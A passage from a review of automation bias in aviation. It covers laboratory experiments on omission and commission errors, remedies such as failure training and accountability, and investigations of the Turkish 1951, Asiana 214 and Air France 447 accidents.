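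The flight task results are also hard to explain by effort. The gauges were on the same small screen as the aid's messages, so students could check an instruction at a glance. If people skip checks because they are laborious, a 65% commission error rate is surprisingly high. Competition from the joystick task would explain it better, but the aided students tracked no better than the others, so neither account fits all of the data.

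The car and reactor scenarios showed a different influence, a preference for acting over doing nothing. When the reactor's computer recommended a shutdown and the gauges were normal, the average score was +0.36, so students followed the computer about 68% of the time. When the gauges indicated a need for shutdown and the computer reported no fault, the average was −0.38, and students followed the gauges about as often. In the flight task, the aid always recommended an action, while the gauges generally indicated that no action or a different one was needed. Some of the apparent obedience to the aid may therefore be a readiness to act. An experimenter could test this with an aid that sometimes wrongly reports that no action is needed.

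Trust still mattered, although the students underestimated the aid on average. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (r = −0.44). Skitka's text gives the opposite interpretation, that the students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. But the correlation is with estimated failures, so a negative value means that more suspicious students made fewer errors, as theories of trust would predict.

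### Pilots and a false engine fire

Students who take part in experiments for course credit may not behave like professional pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft, which present most flight information on electronic screens. The pilots flew simulated flights with planted opportunities for omission and commission errors, and they made both kinds. This rules out the explanation that only novices rely on automation in this way.

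In the experiment's best-known event, the automation falsely reported an engine fire that the other indications did not support, and pilots shut the engine down. Afterwards, they justified the decision by recalling several further indications of fire that the simulator had never displayed. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this a phantom memory and reports that it also appeared in a later experiment with crews. In her view, experience can work against pilots here, because they know what an engine fire should look like and tend to see the full pattern when only part of it is present.

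Simple deference to the machine does not easily explain these memories. A pilot who had seen normal gauges and decided to believe the warning should remember a conflict, but these pilots remembered agreement. Perhaps they never looked at the gauges, or looked without taking in the readings. Both possibilities fit the accounts based on effort and attention. However, the pilots reported their memories while defending a decision they had already made, so they may have filled in the missing evidence only when asked for their reasons. An experimenter would need to record their eye movements during the event to find out what they had looked at.

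The false memories also raise a problem for investigators, because a pilot who sincerely reports having checked the engine indications may be wrong, and an interview alone would not reveal the error.

Mosier also describes a 2007 study in which pilots diagnosed faults from cockpit information that was sometimes contradictory. When indications disagreed, the pilots took longer, looked at more information and rechecked it. Under time pressure they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. Pilots who notice a conflict evidently take it seriously, at least when they have time. The study supports the failure-to-check account more directly than the written scenarios do, because its pilots had to search for the information themselves.

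*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots. In both groups, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. This similarity is some reason to think that findings from students apply to pilots, but it does not show that the two groups make errors at the same rate.

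### Advice that comes before the pilot's own thinking

Pilots can use a gauge to check whether an engine warning is true, but they have no such instrument for judging a proposed route. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots one of three versions of a computer tool for changing a route during flight. One version let the pilot sketch routes and displayed their consequences. Another also searched for routes that met limits the pilot had set. The most automated version proposed a route without a request from the pilot.

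Pilots who received an automatic proposal tended to explore fewer alternatives and were more inclined to accept a poor route when the tool proposed one. The order of events seems to have mattered. A pilot who has to set the limits first must think about the weather before the computer offers an answer, whereas one who receives a finished route starts by asking whether it is acceptable, and may accept it without considering a better one.

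The result favours the explanation based on saved effort, since the proposal removed the need to search. It also extends the idea of a commission error beyond disregarding a contradictory instrument. To find contrary evidence, these pilots would have had to work out a better route themselves, which takes far more effort than glancing at a gauge.

### Steady reliability and missed failures

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) examined what makes people monitor less. Across two experiments, 40 participants flew a desktop simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while automation monitored the gauges and corrected faults. They also had to catch any fault the automation missed.

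*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the set-up of one such experiment, with 24 adults aged 19 to 43. Sixteen faults occurred in each ten-minute block. At high reliability, the automation corrected 14 (87.5%) and left two for the participant. At low reliability, it corrected nine (56.25%) and left seven. Reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

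In the first block, the constant-reliability and varying-reliability groups did not differ significantly in detecting faults that the automation missed. In every later block, the varying-reliability group caught significantly more. After the fourth block, it caught over 80%, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. For the last twenty minutes, the experimenters switched off the automated monitoring. The constant-reliability group improved but still detected fewer faults than the varying-reliability group, although the two had performed about equally well during training, when they did everything by hand.

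Within the constant group, people monitored automation that missed seven faults in sixteen about as poorly as automation that missed two, and the difference was not significant. This is a problem for the argument that rare checking is a sensible division of attention. Under the cost model for checking, people facing seven missed faults should check about 1.9 times as often as people facing two. But the evidence is thin, because if the experimenters split the participants evenly, each subgroup had only six people, and a real difference could easily have failed to reach significance.

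The instructions may also have encouraged participants to neglect the gauges. The experimenters told them to concentrate on steering and fuel because the gauges were automated, and then told them to supervise the automation as well. This cannot explain the difference in detection between the constant and varying conditions, because everyone had the same instructions, but it may have lowered detection in both.

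The most informative result came when Parasuraman and colleagues removed the other tasks. People who only had to watch the gauges detected failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or varied. This suggests that limited attention explains missed failures better than laziness or shared responsibility does. It also counts against Young and Stanton's idea that attention shrinks when there is little to do, at least over half an hour. The result may not apply to a remote pilot in the sixth hour of a quiet shift.

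The 1992 report includes another experiment, in which the computer took over one of three tasks for ten minutes at a time. The automated task contained small, deliberate deviations. When asked afterwards what they had noticed, participants reported 50% of the deviations in steering, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management. Automation helped with the other tasks. Steering, for example, improved when the computer handled the gauges or the fuel, though such gains generally shrank with practice. Skitka's students showed no such improvement, perhaps because their aid only announced what to do and they still had to press every button.

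### When the autopilot hides the evidence

The aids in these experiments advised people or monitored systems for them. An autopilot can also cause an omission error, even when it is working correctly. If an engine loses power, the aircraft tends to turn and roll towards that engine. A pilot flying by hand feels herself correcting for this, but an autopilot makes the same corrections and keeps the aircraft level, which prevents the movement that would have alerted her.

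*Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight* (Van den Eijkel, 2023) tested the hypothesis that pilots detect an engine failure and a gradual build-up of ice later when the autopilot is on. Twenty licensed airline pilots flew a simulated light twin-engine aircraft at Delft University of Technology and encountered each problem with and without the autopilot.

The difference in detection time was not significant for the engine failure and only marginal for the ice, but the way pilots discovered the problem clearly changed. Van den Eijkel suggests that the extra attention the autopilot leaves for the instruments may offset the clearer cues from hand-flying. With twenty pilots, the experiment may have been too small to reveal a moderate delay, so it does not show that masking is harmless.

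Pilots who rested their hands on the controls detected problems significantly sooner. The thesis treats this as part of active monitoring. The controls themselves may have given useful information, or pilots who keep their hands there may be more watchful in general. An experimenter could separate these explanations by assigning hand position at random. If the controls are what matters, the finding is discouraging for remote pilots, unless the ground station's controls are designed to move with those on the aircraft.

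Van den Eijkel's experiment also limits what can be concluded from the others. The strongest effects came from aids designed to monitor for pilots. Simply having automation on did not stop pilots from noticing things.

### From the simulator to the flight deck

The aids in the laboratory failed very often. Skitka's students experienced twelve failures in about 67 minutes, or one every five and a half minutes, which is about a million times the rate of a function that fails once in 100,000 hours. Frequent failures ought to make people more suspicious, so pilots who have never seen a failure might be even less prepared for one. Parasuraman and colleagues likewise expected complacency to limit performance at reliabilities between 99% and 100%. But they had found no difference between reliabilities of 56% and 87.5%, which gives little basis for extrapolating the results in either direction. The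 experiments establish only that people can over-rely on an aid even when they know it fails often.

Each student faced only six failures, so a single error changes a student's rate by 17 percentage points. The first failure matters most for aviation, because a pilot may meet only one in a career, and a second false engine fire in the same session would make anyone suspicious. An average over all six includes responses from students who had already been warned by an earlier failure. If they learned from their mistakes, the average understates how often people fall for the first one.

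The errors also had almost no consequences for the participants. In both desktop tasks, a gauge that nobody corrected returned to normal after ten seconds. Participants who thought a missed fault did no harm had little reason to check for one, so some of the neglect may have been a reasonable response to a trivial task. Real danger could make pilots check more carefully, but it could also make them act faster, as students did when they imagined that leaving a reactor running might release radiation. In the engine-fire event, the report was likewise alarming and doing nothing seemed dangerous, and pilots responded with an unnecessary shutdown.

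The student experiment was also easier than a cockpit because Skitka told students that the gauges were always right, so following the aid against a gauge was an error by definition. Real gauges can fail. Suppose that a gauge is right 99% of the time, that it fails independently of the aid, and that the two disagree because exactly one of them is wrong. If the aid is right 94% of the time, the gauge has about an 86% chance of being right in that disagreement. If the aid is right 99.9% of the time, the aid has about a 91% chance of being right, and a pilot who follows it against the gauge is making the better decision. As aids improve, some of what would be scored as a commission error in the laboratory becomes good judgement. The pilot still has to notice the disagreement, because a third source may show which one is right.

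Skitka and Parasuraman's teams also scripted their aids' errors, so the results do not directly establish how people respond to an aid based on machine learning. A learned system's errors depend on what it encounters. For example, a traffic-detection camera might miss a light aircraft against a low sun, just when the pilot cannot see it either. Skitka's unaided students caught 97% of the events that the aid missed, because those events were no harder to see than the rest. To measure over-reliance on the camera, an experimenter would have to test an unaided group in the same low sun. Otherwise, the experimenter would attribute missed aircraft to over-reliance even when nobody could have seen them.

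## Experiments on reducing automation bias

Each explanation of automation bias suggests its own remedy, such as making people justify their decisions, training them differently or changing the display. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies by making an automated aid fail and counting how many people still miss the problem or follow the bad advice.

### Accountability

In the pilot experiment that included the false engine fire, Mosier, Skitka and Heers also varied how accountable pilots were for their performance. This had no significant effect, but pilots who felt more accountable checked more and made fewer errors.

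The researchers made that second comparison after the experiment, and it cannot show that feeling responsible led pilots to check the instruments, because a conscientious pilot may do both. The imposed accountability may also have added little, because professional pilots already know that they could lose their licence over a serious mistake.

Accountability has worked better with students, who, unlike pilots, have no licence to lose. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification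 errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable. People using an aid that is wrong four times in ten have constant reminders to check it, so the result may not carry over to a pilot whose aid last failed years ago, if ever.

### A second crew member

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. In her experiment with 144 students, Skitka tested whether a second person reduces automation bias. Of the students, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in pairs. The "pilot" in each pair steered and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped to watch the gauges and map while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work. Pairs did not differ significantly from students working alone in omission or commission errors.

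If two people each missed 31% of events, the average across all crews, and watched independently, both would miss

0.31 × 0.31 ≈ 0.10

or about 10%. A pair should then have missed about 0.6 of the six unannounced events, compared with the 1.85 that crews missed on average. Given the spread in the scores, a difference of about 0.75 events between pairs and single students would have been large enough to reach significance. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the full benefit of an independent second observer, though it could have overlooked a modest one. An engineer who multiplies two pilots' miss rates, as if the pilots were separate safety devices, will be too optimistic.

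The reason for the failure is less clear. Each student may have left the monitoring to the other (social loafing), but the multiplication problems also competed for the co-pilot's attention. Giving some co-pilots no task except monitoring could separate these explanations. A parallel NASA study found that professional crews made automation errors too, but it had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it could not measure what the second pilot contributed.

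### Warning people about the bias

Skitka's experiment with pairs also compared three sets of instructions. The experimenters told one group of students that they could check the aid against the gauges and map, and this group made an average of 3.84 commission errors out of six. They told a second group that they must check, and this group made 3.31. They told the third group the same, but also explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, and this group made 2.59. Showing half of the students the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid had no significant effect.

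Skitka concludes that explaining the bias reduced commission errors while an order to verify did not, but her figures support only part of this. She reports a value of 12.80 for the F statistic, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. The value calculated from her averages and standard deviations is only about 3.8, if each group contained 32 crews. By this calculation, students who learned about the bias made fewer commission errors than students given ordinary instructions. Their advantage over students simply told to verify was 0.72 errors, which could easily be due to chance.

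No set of instructions reduced omission errors. A wrong instruction from the aid gives a person something to check at a particular moment, but when the aid misses an event, nothing on its display prompts a check, and the person has to keep looking at gauges that are nearly always normal.

### Letting the aid fail in training

Trainers can also make an aid fail while people are learning to use it. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared this with a warning alone. They recruited 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system and later excluded one. An automated aid raised an alarm when it found a fault, diagnosed the cause and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail. During training, half saw it miss two faults out of ten, while the others saw it catch all ten.

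In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Among students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen misses in training. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second overlooked it. Experiencing one miss had apparently helped the first group about as much as the training had helped the second. Each group had only about a dozen students, so 18% represents two people, but the initial difference was statistically significant.

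For the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. Those who had seen missed alarms in training did no better than the others. Conversely, in an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, wrong diagnoses during training led people to check diagnoses more thoroughly, but not to monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. People evidently learn to distrust the function that failed, so trainers have to demonstrate missed alarms and wrong advice separately. The remote pilot of a cargo aircraft would need to practise both with traffic that the radar fails to show and with a recommended avoidance manoeuvre that is unsafe.

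In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave the same kind of life-support task to 88 students who had first passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed the final wrong diagnosis (20.4%), as did two of the 44 who had (4.5%). The length of the successful run had no significant effect, although the researchers had expected a longer run to make people less careful. But even 20 correct diagnoses is a very short record compared with a pilot's career.

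In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for students who had not. Their trust ratings fell sharply after the failure and partly recovered over the next ten correct diagnoses, but they kept checking more than the other students throughout the two hours. An airline that tracked only trust ratings might have concluded that the failure's effect on checking was fading.

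Reichenbach and colleagues also recorded which readings students opened, and questioned them immediately after the final failure. This provides some of the evidence missing from the false engine fire, where nobody knew what the pilots had looked at. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four seemed to have little or no awareness of what they had seen. Only one apparently understood the contradiction and still sided with the aid. The proportions are uncertain with so few cases, but they suggest that a checklist requiring pilots to open the right page may not make them take in what is on it.

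*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that practice alone does not overcome complacency and that training cannot prevent automation bias. The training experiments are consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some people still made errors after seeing the aid fail. Both experiments tested people within hours of the failure, but airline pilots may go months between simulator sessions, so a lasting benefit has yet to be shown.

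### Showing a condition or commanding an action

A status display shows the aircraft's condition, while a command display shows the pilot what to do. The difference matters in icing because ice on the wing and ice on the tailplane can both cause a loss of control but need nearly opposite recoveries. The pilot lowers the nose and adds power after a wing stall, but generally pulls back and retracts the flaps after a tailplane stall.

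Sarter and Schroeder tested status and command displays in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001). Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had neither. Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice. With inaccurate information, pilots did worse than those without a display, especially when they had a command display or the icing conditions were unfamiliar.

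A pilot who reads "tailplane ice" still has to choose a response, and may notice that the aircraft is not behaving as expected. A command gives her less reason to think about the cause. The airline pilots who received finished routes in Layton, Smith and McCoy's planning experiment likewise explored fewer alternatives. But status information is also an automated cue, and the icing experiment shows that it can mislead people too.

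Whether automation should give the pilot a command or show the information first depends on how much time the pilot has. Two airliners on converging paths may need coordinated manoeuvres within seconds, and their crews could not reliably work these out from a traffic display. A command is therefore reasonable, despite the greater harm if it is wrong. A pilot planning a route around a storm has minutes, so it is more reasonable to show the weather before the computer's answer.

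### Explanations and stated confidence

Designers often hope that an explanation will increase trust in an aid. An increase is useful only if the person distinguishes better between good advice and bad. Let h be the share of correct advice that an operator accepts, and f the share of wrong advice that she accepts. If the aid is right with probability r, and she makes the right decision only by accepting correct advice or rejecting wrong advice, her overall accuracy is

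A = r·h + (1 − r)·(1 − f)

Suppose that the aid is right 95% of the time and that an explanation raises h, the share of correct advice the operator follows, from 85% to 97%, but also raises f, the share of wrong advice the operator follows, from 40% to 80%. Accuracy improves from about 84% to 93%, even though the operator now follows twice as much of the wrong advice. An experimenter who reported only trust and overall accuracy would call the explanation a success, although the operator has become much less effective at catching the aid's errors. Better calibrated trust would widen the gap between h and f.

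Advice that resembles the operator's own thinking raises the same problem. Hilburn, Westin and Borst (2014), in *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?*, recorded how 16 air traffic controllers resolved simulated conflicts between aircraft. They later showed the controllers their own solutions, disguised so that they would not recognise them, and different but workable solutions from colleagues, all presented as computer advice. Controllers accepted advice that matched their own strategy more often. Such advice may therefore reduce disuse, in which operators reject sound advice. The result does not show that controllers would catch unsafe advice, and a familiar style could make an error harder to spot.

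*An Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI) Framework for Improving Trust*, by Sanchez Hernandez, Ayo and Panagiotakopoulos, reports a 2021 survey of what 34 experts, including controllers, airport specialists and software developers, wanted from AI tools. They preferred explanations based on the main factors behind a solution, specific examples and visuals. They also wanted to know when a tool was likely to perform badly. This last request is the most relevant to calibration, because an operator who knows that the radar performs badly near ridges can check more there and less elsewhere. But the survey recorded preferences, and people may prefer a persuasive explanation to one that helps them find an error.

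An aid could provide such a warning by giving a confidence level with each piece of advice. Students made sensible choices in Skitka's written scenarios, which stated how reliable each source was, but not in her flight task, where they knew only that the aid was imperfect. Specific figures may therefore help more than a general caution, although the scenarios involved no time pressure. The figures must also be accurate, because if an aid shows 99% confidence in advice that is right only 80% of the time, a pilot who believes the figure will check too little.

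### Skills needed for checking

All these remedies assume that the operator can work out the right answer once she decides to check. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) describes a test of that ability by Stephen Casner's team at NASA. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator while the experimenters removed automation in stages. They first switched off the autopilot, so the pilots steered by hand using the computer's guidance. They then removed the guidance, and finally switched off everything, so the pilots had to keep track of the aircraft's position and route in their heads.

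The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft held up reasonably well, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what should happen next. When the experimenters introduced faults in the airspeed, altitude or heading indications, pilots generally noticed a problem but investigated it less well. A pilot may therefore recognise that the automation and a gauge disagree but be unable to tell which is wrong.

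The study does not directly measure how much skill the pilots had lost, which would require earlier scores from the same people or a comparable group who had used less automation. Casner's team nevertheless recommends practice in flight or in simulators, and suggests teaching pilots to monitor automation actively. The type of practice matters because a pilot who turns off the autopilot but still follows the computer's guidance mainly practices hand-flying skills, which had held up best.

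### Ranking the remedies

The evidence is strongest for exposing people to failures during training, because two experiments found that this greatly reduced errors for the type of failure they had experienced. The extra work it creates afterwards depends on the function. Reichenbach and colleagues found no significant increase in the time students took to verify a diagnosis. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, however, students who had seen missed alarms made 19.06 requests for information per minute while the system appeared normal, compared with 14.43 for the others. That is about a third more requests, and a remote pilot supervising five aircraft may not have time for them. The training also takes simulator hours, because each type of failure has to be demonstrated separately.

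Status displays come next. An experiment with pilots supports them, but the groups were small, and pilots need time to turn a diagnosis into an action. Explaining automation bias takes little classroom time, but the evidence comes from students and covers only commission errors. Accountability has had mixed results. Requiring pilots to document their decisions takes extra time, and fear of blame could discourage them from reporting mistakes.

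Explanations and stated confidence rank lower because the controller experiment measured only acceptance and the survey only preferences. They also give the crew or controller more to read during a busy period. A "Verify" prompt costs almost nothing but did not reduce errors. A second crew member is the most expensive remedy and did not measurably reduce automation bias among students, though a second pilot does much more than check the automation. Practice in diagnosis is not ranked because no experiment here tested whether it reduces bias. It takes simulator time or adds workload in flight, but a pilot who distrusts the automation and lacks diagnostic skill may have nothing better to rely on.

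## What accident investigations show about reliance on automation

Accident investigators, unlike experimenters, cannot repeat a flight without the automation to see whether the crew would have done better. They also do not always call what they find automation bias, and they often describe something different.

### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul was approaching Amsterdam. The captain was instructing a first officer who was still gaining experience on the route, while a safety pilot observed (Lacagnina, 2010, *Automation at Odds*). The autopilot was following the glideslope, a radio beam that marks the correct descent path, and the autothrottle was controlling engine power.

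The autothrottle took the aircraft's height from one of two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. At 1,950 feet, according to AVweb's *Faulty Altimeter Downed Boeing 737, Investigators Say*, this altimeter wrongly indicated that the aircraft was at ground level. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) gives the reading as −8 feet. The autothrottle then cut thrust, as it normally does just before touchdown. The autopilot was still following the glideslope, and with so little thrust it could do so only by raising the nose, which slowed the aircraft further and brought it closer to a stall.

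Low power would not have looked wrong at first. A Flight Safety Foundation summary notes that controllers had brought the aircraft in high and close to the runway, and an aircraft descending onto the glideslope from above needs little thrust. Once it reached the glideslope, however, the power should have increased. From then on, the crew could have recognised that something was wrong from the idle throttles, falling speed and rising nose. The altimeter's failure was also visible in the cockpit. The crew added thrust only when the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, activated just below 500 feet, according to *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 Feb 2009*. An aircraft descending at a normal rate takes about two minutes to get from 1,950 feet to that height.

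Nine of the 135 people aboard died, including all three pilots, so investigators had to infer what the crew believed. The Dutch board attributed the accident to "a convergence of circumstances": the controllers' handling of the flight, the altimeter fault and the crew's departures from procedure, chiefly neglecting or dismissing signs that they should abandon the landing. According to the summary published with Dekker's *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation into accident of TK1951* (2009), investigators concluded that the crew should have abandoned the landing at 1,000 feet because the approach was already unstable.

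Albright's *Case Study Turkish Airlines 1951* emphasises what happened before the flight. The radio altimeter was the airline's most frequent maintenance complaint on this aircraft type, and the accident aircraft's autothrottle had wrongly cut thrust on two earlier flights. Boeing knew that a faulty altimeter could cause this but reasoned that other cockpit warnings would be enough to alert the crew. The design therefore depended on the assumption that pilots would notice those warnings. Faulty readings from a single sensor also set off the events that led to both Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

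Albright thinks the Dutch investigators blamed Boeing's design and mentioned the crew only in passing. According to Wikipedia's *Turkish Airlines Flight 1951*, a 2020 New York Times investigation claimed that the Dutch investigators had excluded or played down criticism of Boeing under pressure from the company and US officials. So people can agree on the sequence of events but disagree about how much of it to attribute to the pilots' reliance on the autothrottle.

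### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 of the South Korean airline Asiana was approaching San Francisco in clear weather. The pilot flying was training as a 777 captain, and the captain supervising him was on his first flight as an instructor. A third pilot was observing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the sequence of events in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014).

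The aircraft was well above the correct path, so the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called flight level change to descend faster. This mode flies towards whatever altitude the crew has set. Less than a minute earlier, he had set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, so the aircraft began to climb. He had apparently forgotten the setting, according to Bramble, an NTSB speaker quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. The pilot then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Overriding the levers by hand put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode that leaves the levers where the pilot put them and does not control speed. HOLD appeared in green in front of each pilot, but none of the three noticed the change.

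The pilot flying later told investigators he thought the autothrottle was "always working", as Jacobsen reports in *Pilot in Asiana crash was 'very concerned' about routine landing*. His belief had some basis, because a 777 autothrottle that is off will normally switch itself on and add power if speed falls too low, a feature pilots call wakeup. But wakeup does not operate when the autothrottle is in HOLD mode. A participant in the NTSB's board meeting points out, in an account published by Informa Markets, that the crew would have had this protection if they had disconnected the autothrottle completely. They also came close to restoring speed control by accident. Each pilot has a flight director, which displays steering guidance. If both had been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have returned to holding the approach speed of 137 knots, but the crew's switching always left at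 least one on.

At 500 feet, where the airline required a stable approach, the two most obvious indications were reassuring. The speed had just reached 137 knots, and the lights beside the runway would have shown the aircraft slightly above the correct path. But the thrust levers were still at idle, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of the required 700 or so. The NTSB considers that the idle thrust and high descent rate should have made the crew abandon the landing.

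The speed continued to fall. Cox, who was the NTSB's operational factors investigator, calculates in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that a pilot advanced the throttles 28 seconds after the speed dropped below 137 knots, by which time it was 109 knots. The crew became aware of the problem at about 200 feet but did not start to climb away until they were below 100 feet, too late to avoid hitting a seawall. Three passengers died. The aircraft had a low-speed alert, but engineers had designed it for cruising flight, where a crew has far more height to recover.

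Cox found that many other 777 pilots did not know about the exception either. Boeing's manual was unclear about it, the airline's training slides omitted it, and the simulator session demonstrated wakeup only in conditions where it worked, which gave pilots good evidence of the system's performance but a wrong idea of its process. One instructor had encountered the exception several times during approaches and taught it to his students, including the pilot flying. The airline never put his warning in its manuals or passed it to Boeing.

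Asiana also encouraged pilots to use as much automation as possible. The NTSB concluded that the pilot flying would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power if he had practised more hand-flying in training. It attributed the crew's poor monitoring of airspeed to expectancy, workload, fatigue and "automation reliance". According to Military Aerospace, the NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said the crew had over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted. Board member Robert Sumwalt said in an article by the pilots' association AOPA that the pilot had expected the aircraft to do something it was not designed to do. On Sumwalt's reading, the pilot monitored the speed less closely because he had a mistaken belief about the system.

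### Air France 447

The pilots of Air France 447 were alerted when the automation stopped helping them. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying at high altitude from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with two co-pilots at the controls and the captain out of the cockpit. Ice crystals obstructed the pitot probes, tubes on the outside of the aircraft that measure the pressure of the oncoming air to determine speed. According to the *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, the measured speeds then disagreed and the autopilot disconnected. The fly-by-wire computers switched to alternate law, a mode with fewer protections, in which they no longer prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft.

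A co-pilot then made control inputs that destabilised the flight path. The crew did not connect the loss of airspeed information with the procedure for it, and they were late to recognise how far the aircraft had strayed from its path. The aircraft stalled and fell from about 38,000 feet in under four minutes, killing all 228 people aboard, as Karp (2012) reports in *Final AF 447 crash report reiterates speed sensor problems*. The BEA's director said the pilots "had lost their understanding of the situation".

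The crew of Air France 447 had reason to suspect the airspeed readings from the start, because the autopilot disconnected when the readings began to disagree. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the BEA's description of a "temporary inconsistency" in the measured speeds, so a crew that kept the aircraft's attitude and power steady could have waited for it to pass. Later indications were harder to interpret. A stall warning sounded, but the computers rejected angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. The warning could therefore stop in a deep stall and start again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

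Over-reliance poorly describes these four minutes, because the autopilot was no longer flying and the crew did not follow a wrong instruction. Earlier reliance may have contributed, since pilots who leave cruising flight to the autopilot get little practice flying by hand at that altitude. This crew may also have assumed that the aircraft would still protect them from a stall, but nobody survived to confirm this.

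By contrast, the Amsterdam crew left speed control to the autothrottle and did not notice that it had failed. Of the three accidents, this one is closest to an omission error, although the investigators also gave weight to the design, the controllers and the unstable approach. More monitoring might have saved that flight, but the Asiana pilot also needed to understand HOLD mode correctly, and the Air France crew needed practice in flying with unreliable airspeed.

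On both landing approaches, an instructor and an observer also failed to catch the problem in time. This fits the finding that pairs of students did no better than students working alone. The two cases are weak support, though, because accident reports don't cover flights on which the observer spoke up and the crew landed safely.

### What the 2013 working group counted

The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) presents the findings of a group of US regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers who looked beyond individual crashes. The group reviewed 26 accidents and 20 major incidents from around the world, along with 734 reports that US pilots and controllers had submitted voluntarily between 2001 and 2007. It also interviewed eleven airlines, six manufacturers and a training organisation.

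Its most unusual source was the Line Operations Safety Audit, in which trained observers ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights. The group combined results from 9,155 of these flights and more than 2,200 written accounts of crews whose use of automation was either poor or outstanding.

The group classified the accidents according to what the original investigators had written, without analysing them afresh. One accident could fall into several categories.

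| Factor | Share of the 26 accidents |
|---|---|
| Error in manual handling or flight control | Over 60% |
| Pilots out of the control loop and unprepared to take over | Over 50% |
| Reliance on automation reduced awareness of the situation | Over 50% |
| Error in selecting an automation mode | 27% |
| Overconfidence in automation | About 25% |
| Aircraft malfunction | 15% |

There are so few accidents that each one changes a share by about four percentage points, and 27% is only seven accidents. Overconfidence was much less common than being out of the loop, which suggests that investigators often found pilots detached from the flying without concluding that they trusted the automation too much. The figures also depend on what each investigator chose to examine. The group found large differences between agencies, and a factor may be missing from a report only because nobody looked for it.

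The 26 accidents do not include Turkish 1951, Asiana 214 or Air France 447, because the group included only accidents whose final reports were available by July 2009. It noted that several later accidents had revealed similar weaknesses. It also recommended training pilots to manage attitude and power when sensors fail, as the Air France crew needed to do.

Observers recorded an aircraft malfunction on 20% of the ordinary flights, and pilots dealt with these as part of normal work. This is the closest figure to a count of faults that pilots caught. Malfunctions also featured in more than half of the 20 major incidents, which the group treats as cases where pilots limited the danger. These figures cover equipment of all kinds, not just automation. The 20% is not directly comparable with the 15% recorded for accidents, because observers noted any malfunction they saw, while accident investigators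 listed only those that had contributed to the crash.

Pilots also do much more than catch faults. Only one flight in ten followed the plan the crew first entered in the flight management computer. On the rest, the crew had to adapt to changes such as new clearances and weather.

Crews had difficulty with automation on ordinary flights too. Their use of modes contributed to more than 40% of the poor ratings during both the climb and the approach. Checking and calling out each mode change did not fully prevent confusion. The crews who avoided it had worked out beforehand what the aircraft would do in each mode, which takes more than reading a mode name such as HOLD on a display. The group also cites a 2011 Boeing survey of airline pilots, in which 61% reported repeated difficulty completing tasks with the flight management computer during their first six months on their current aircraft type.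 Only 25% said their training had prepared them adequately.

The group credited automation with large improvements in safety, but concluded that pilots sometimes rely on it too much and may be reluctant to intervene. Some pilots said they were reluctant because they lacked confidence in their own flying and had few chances to practise. Operators of Lee and Moray's simulated plant had shown the same pattern. Airlines and trainers told the group that manual skills seemed to be declining, but few had direct evidence because they did not usually measure those skills.

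### Why accident counts cannot measure trust

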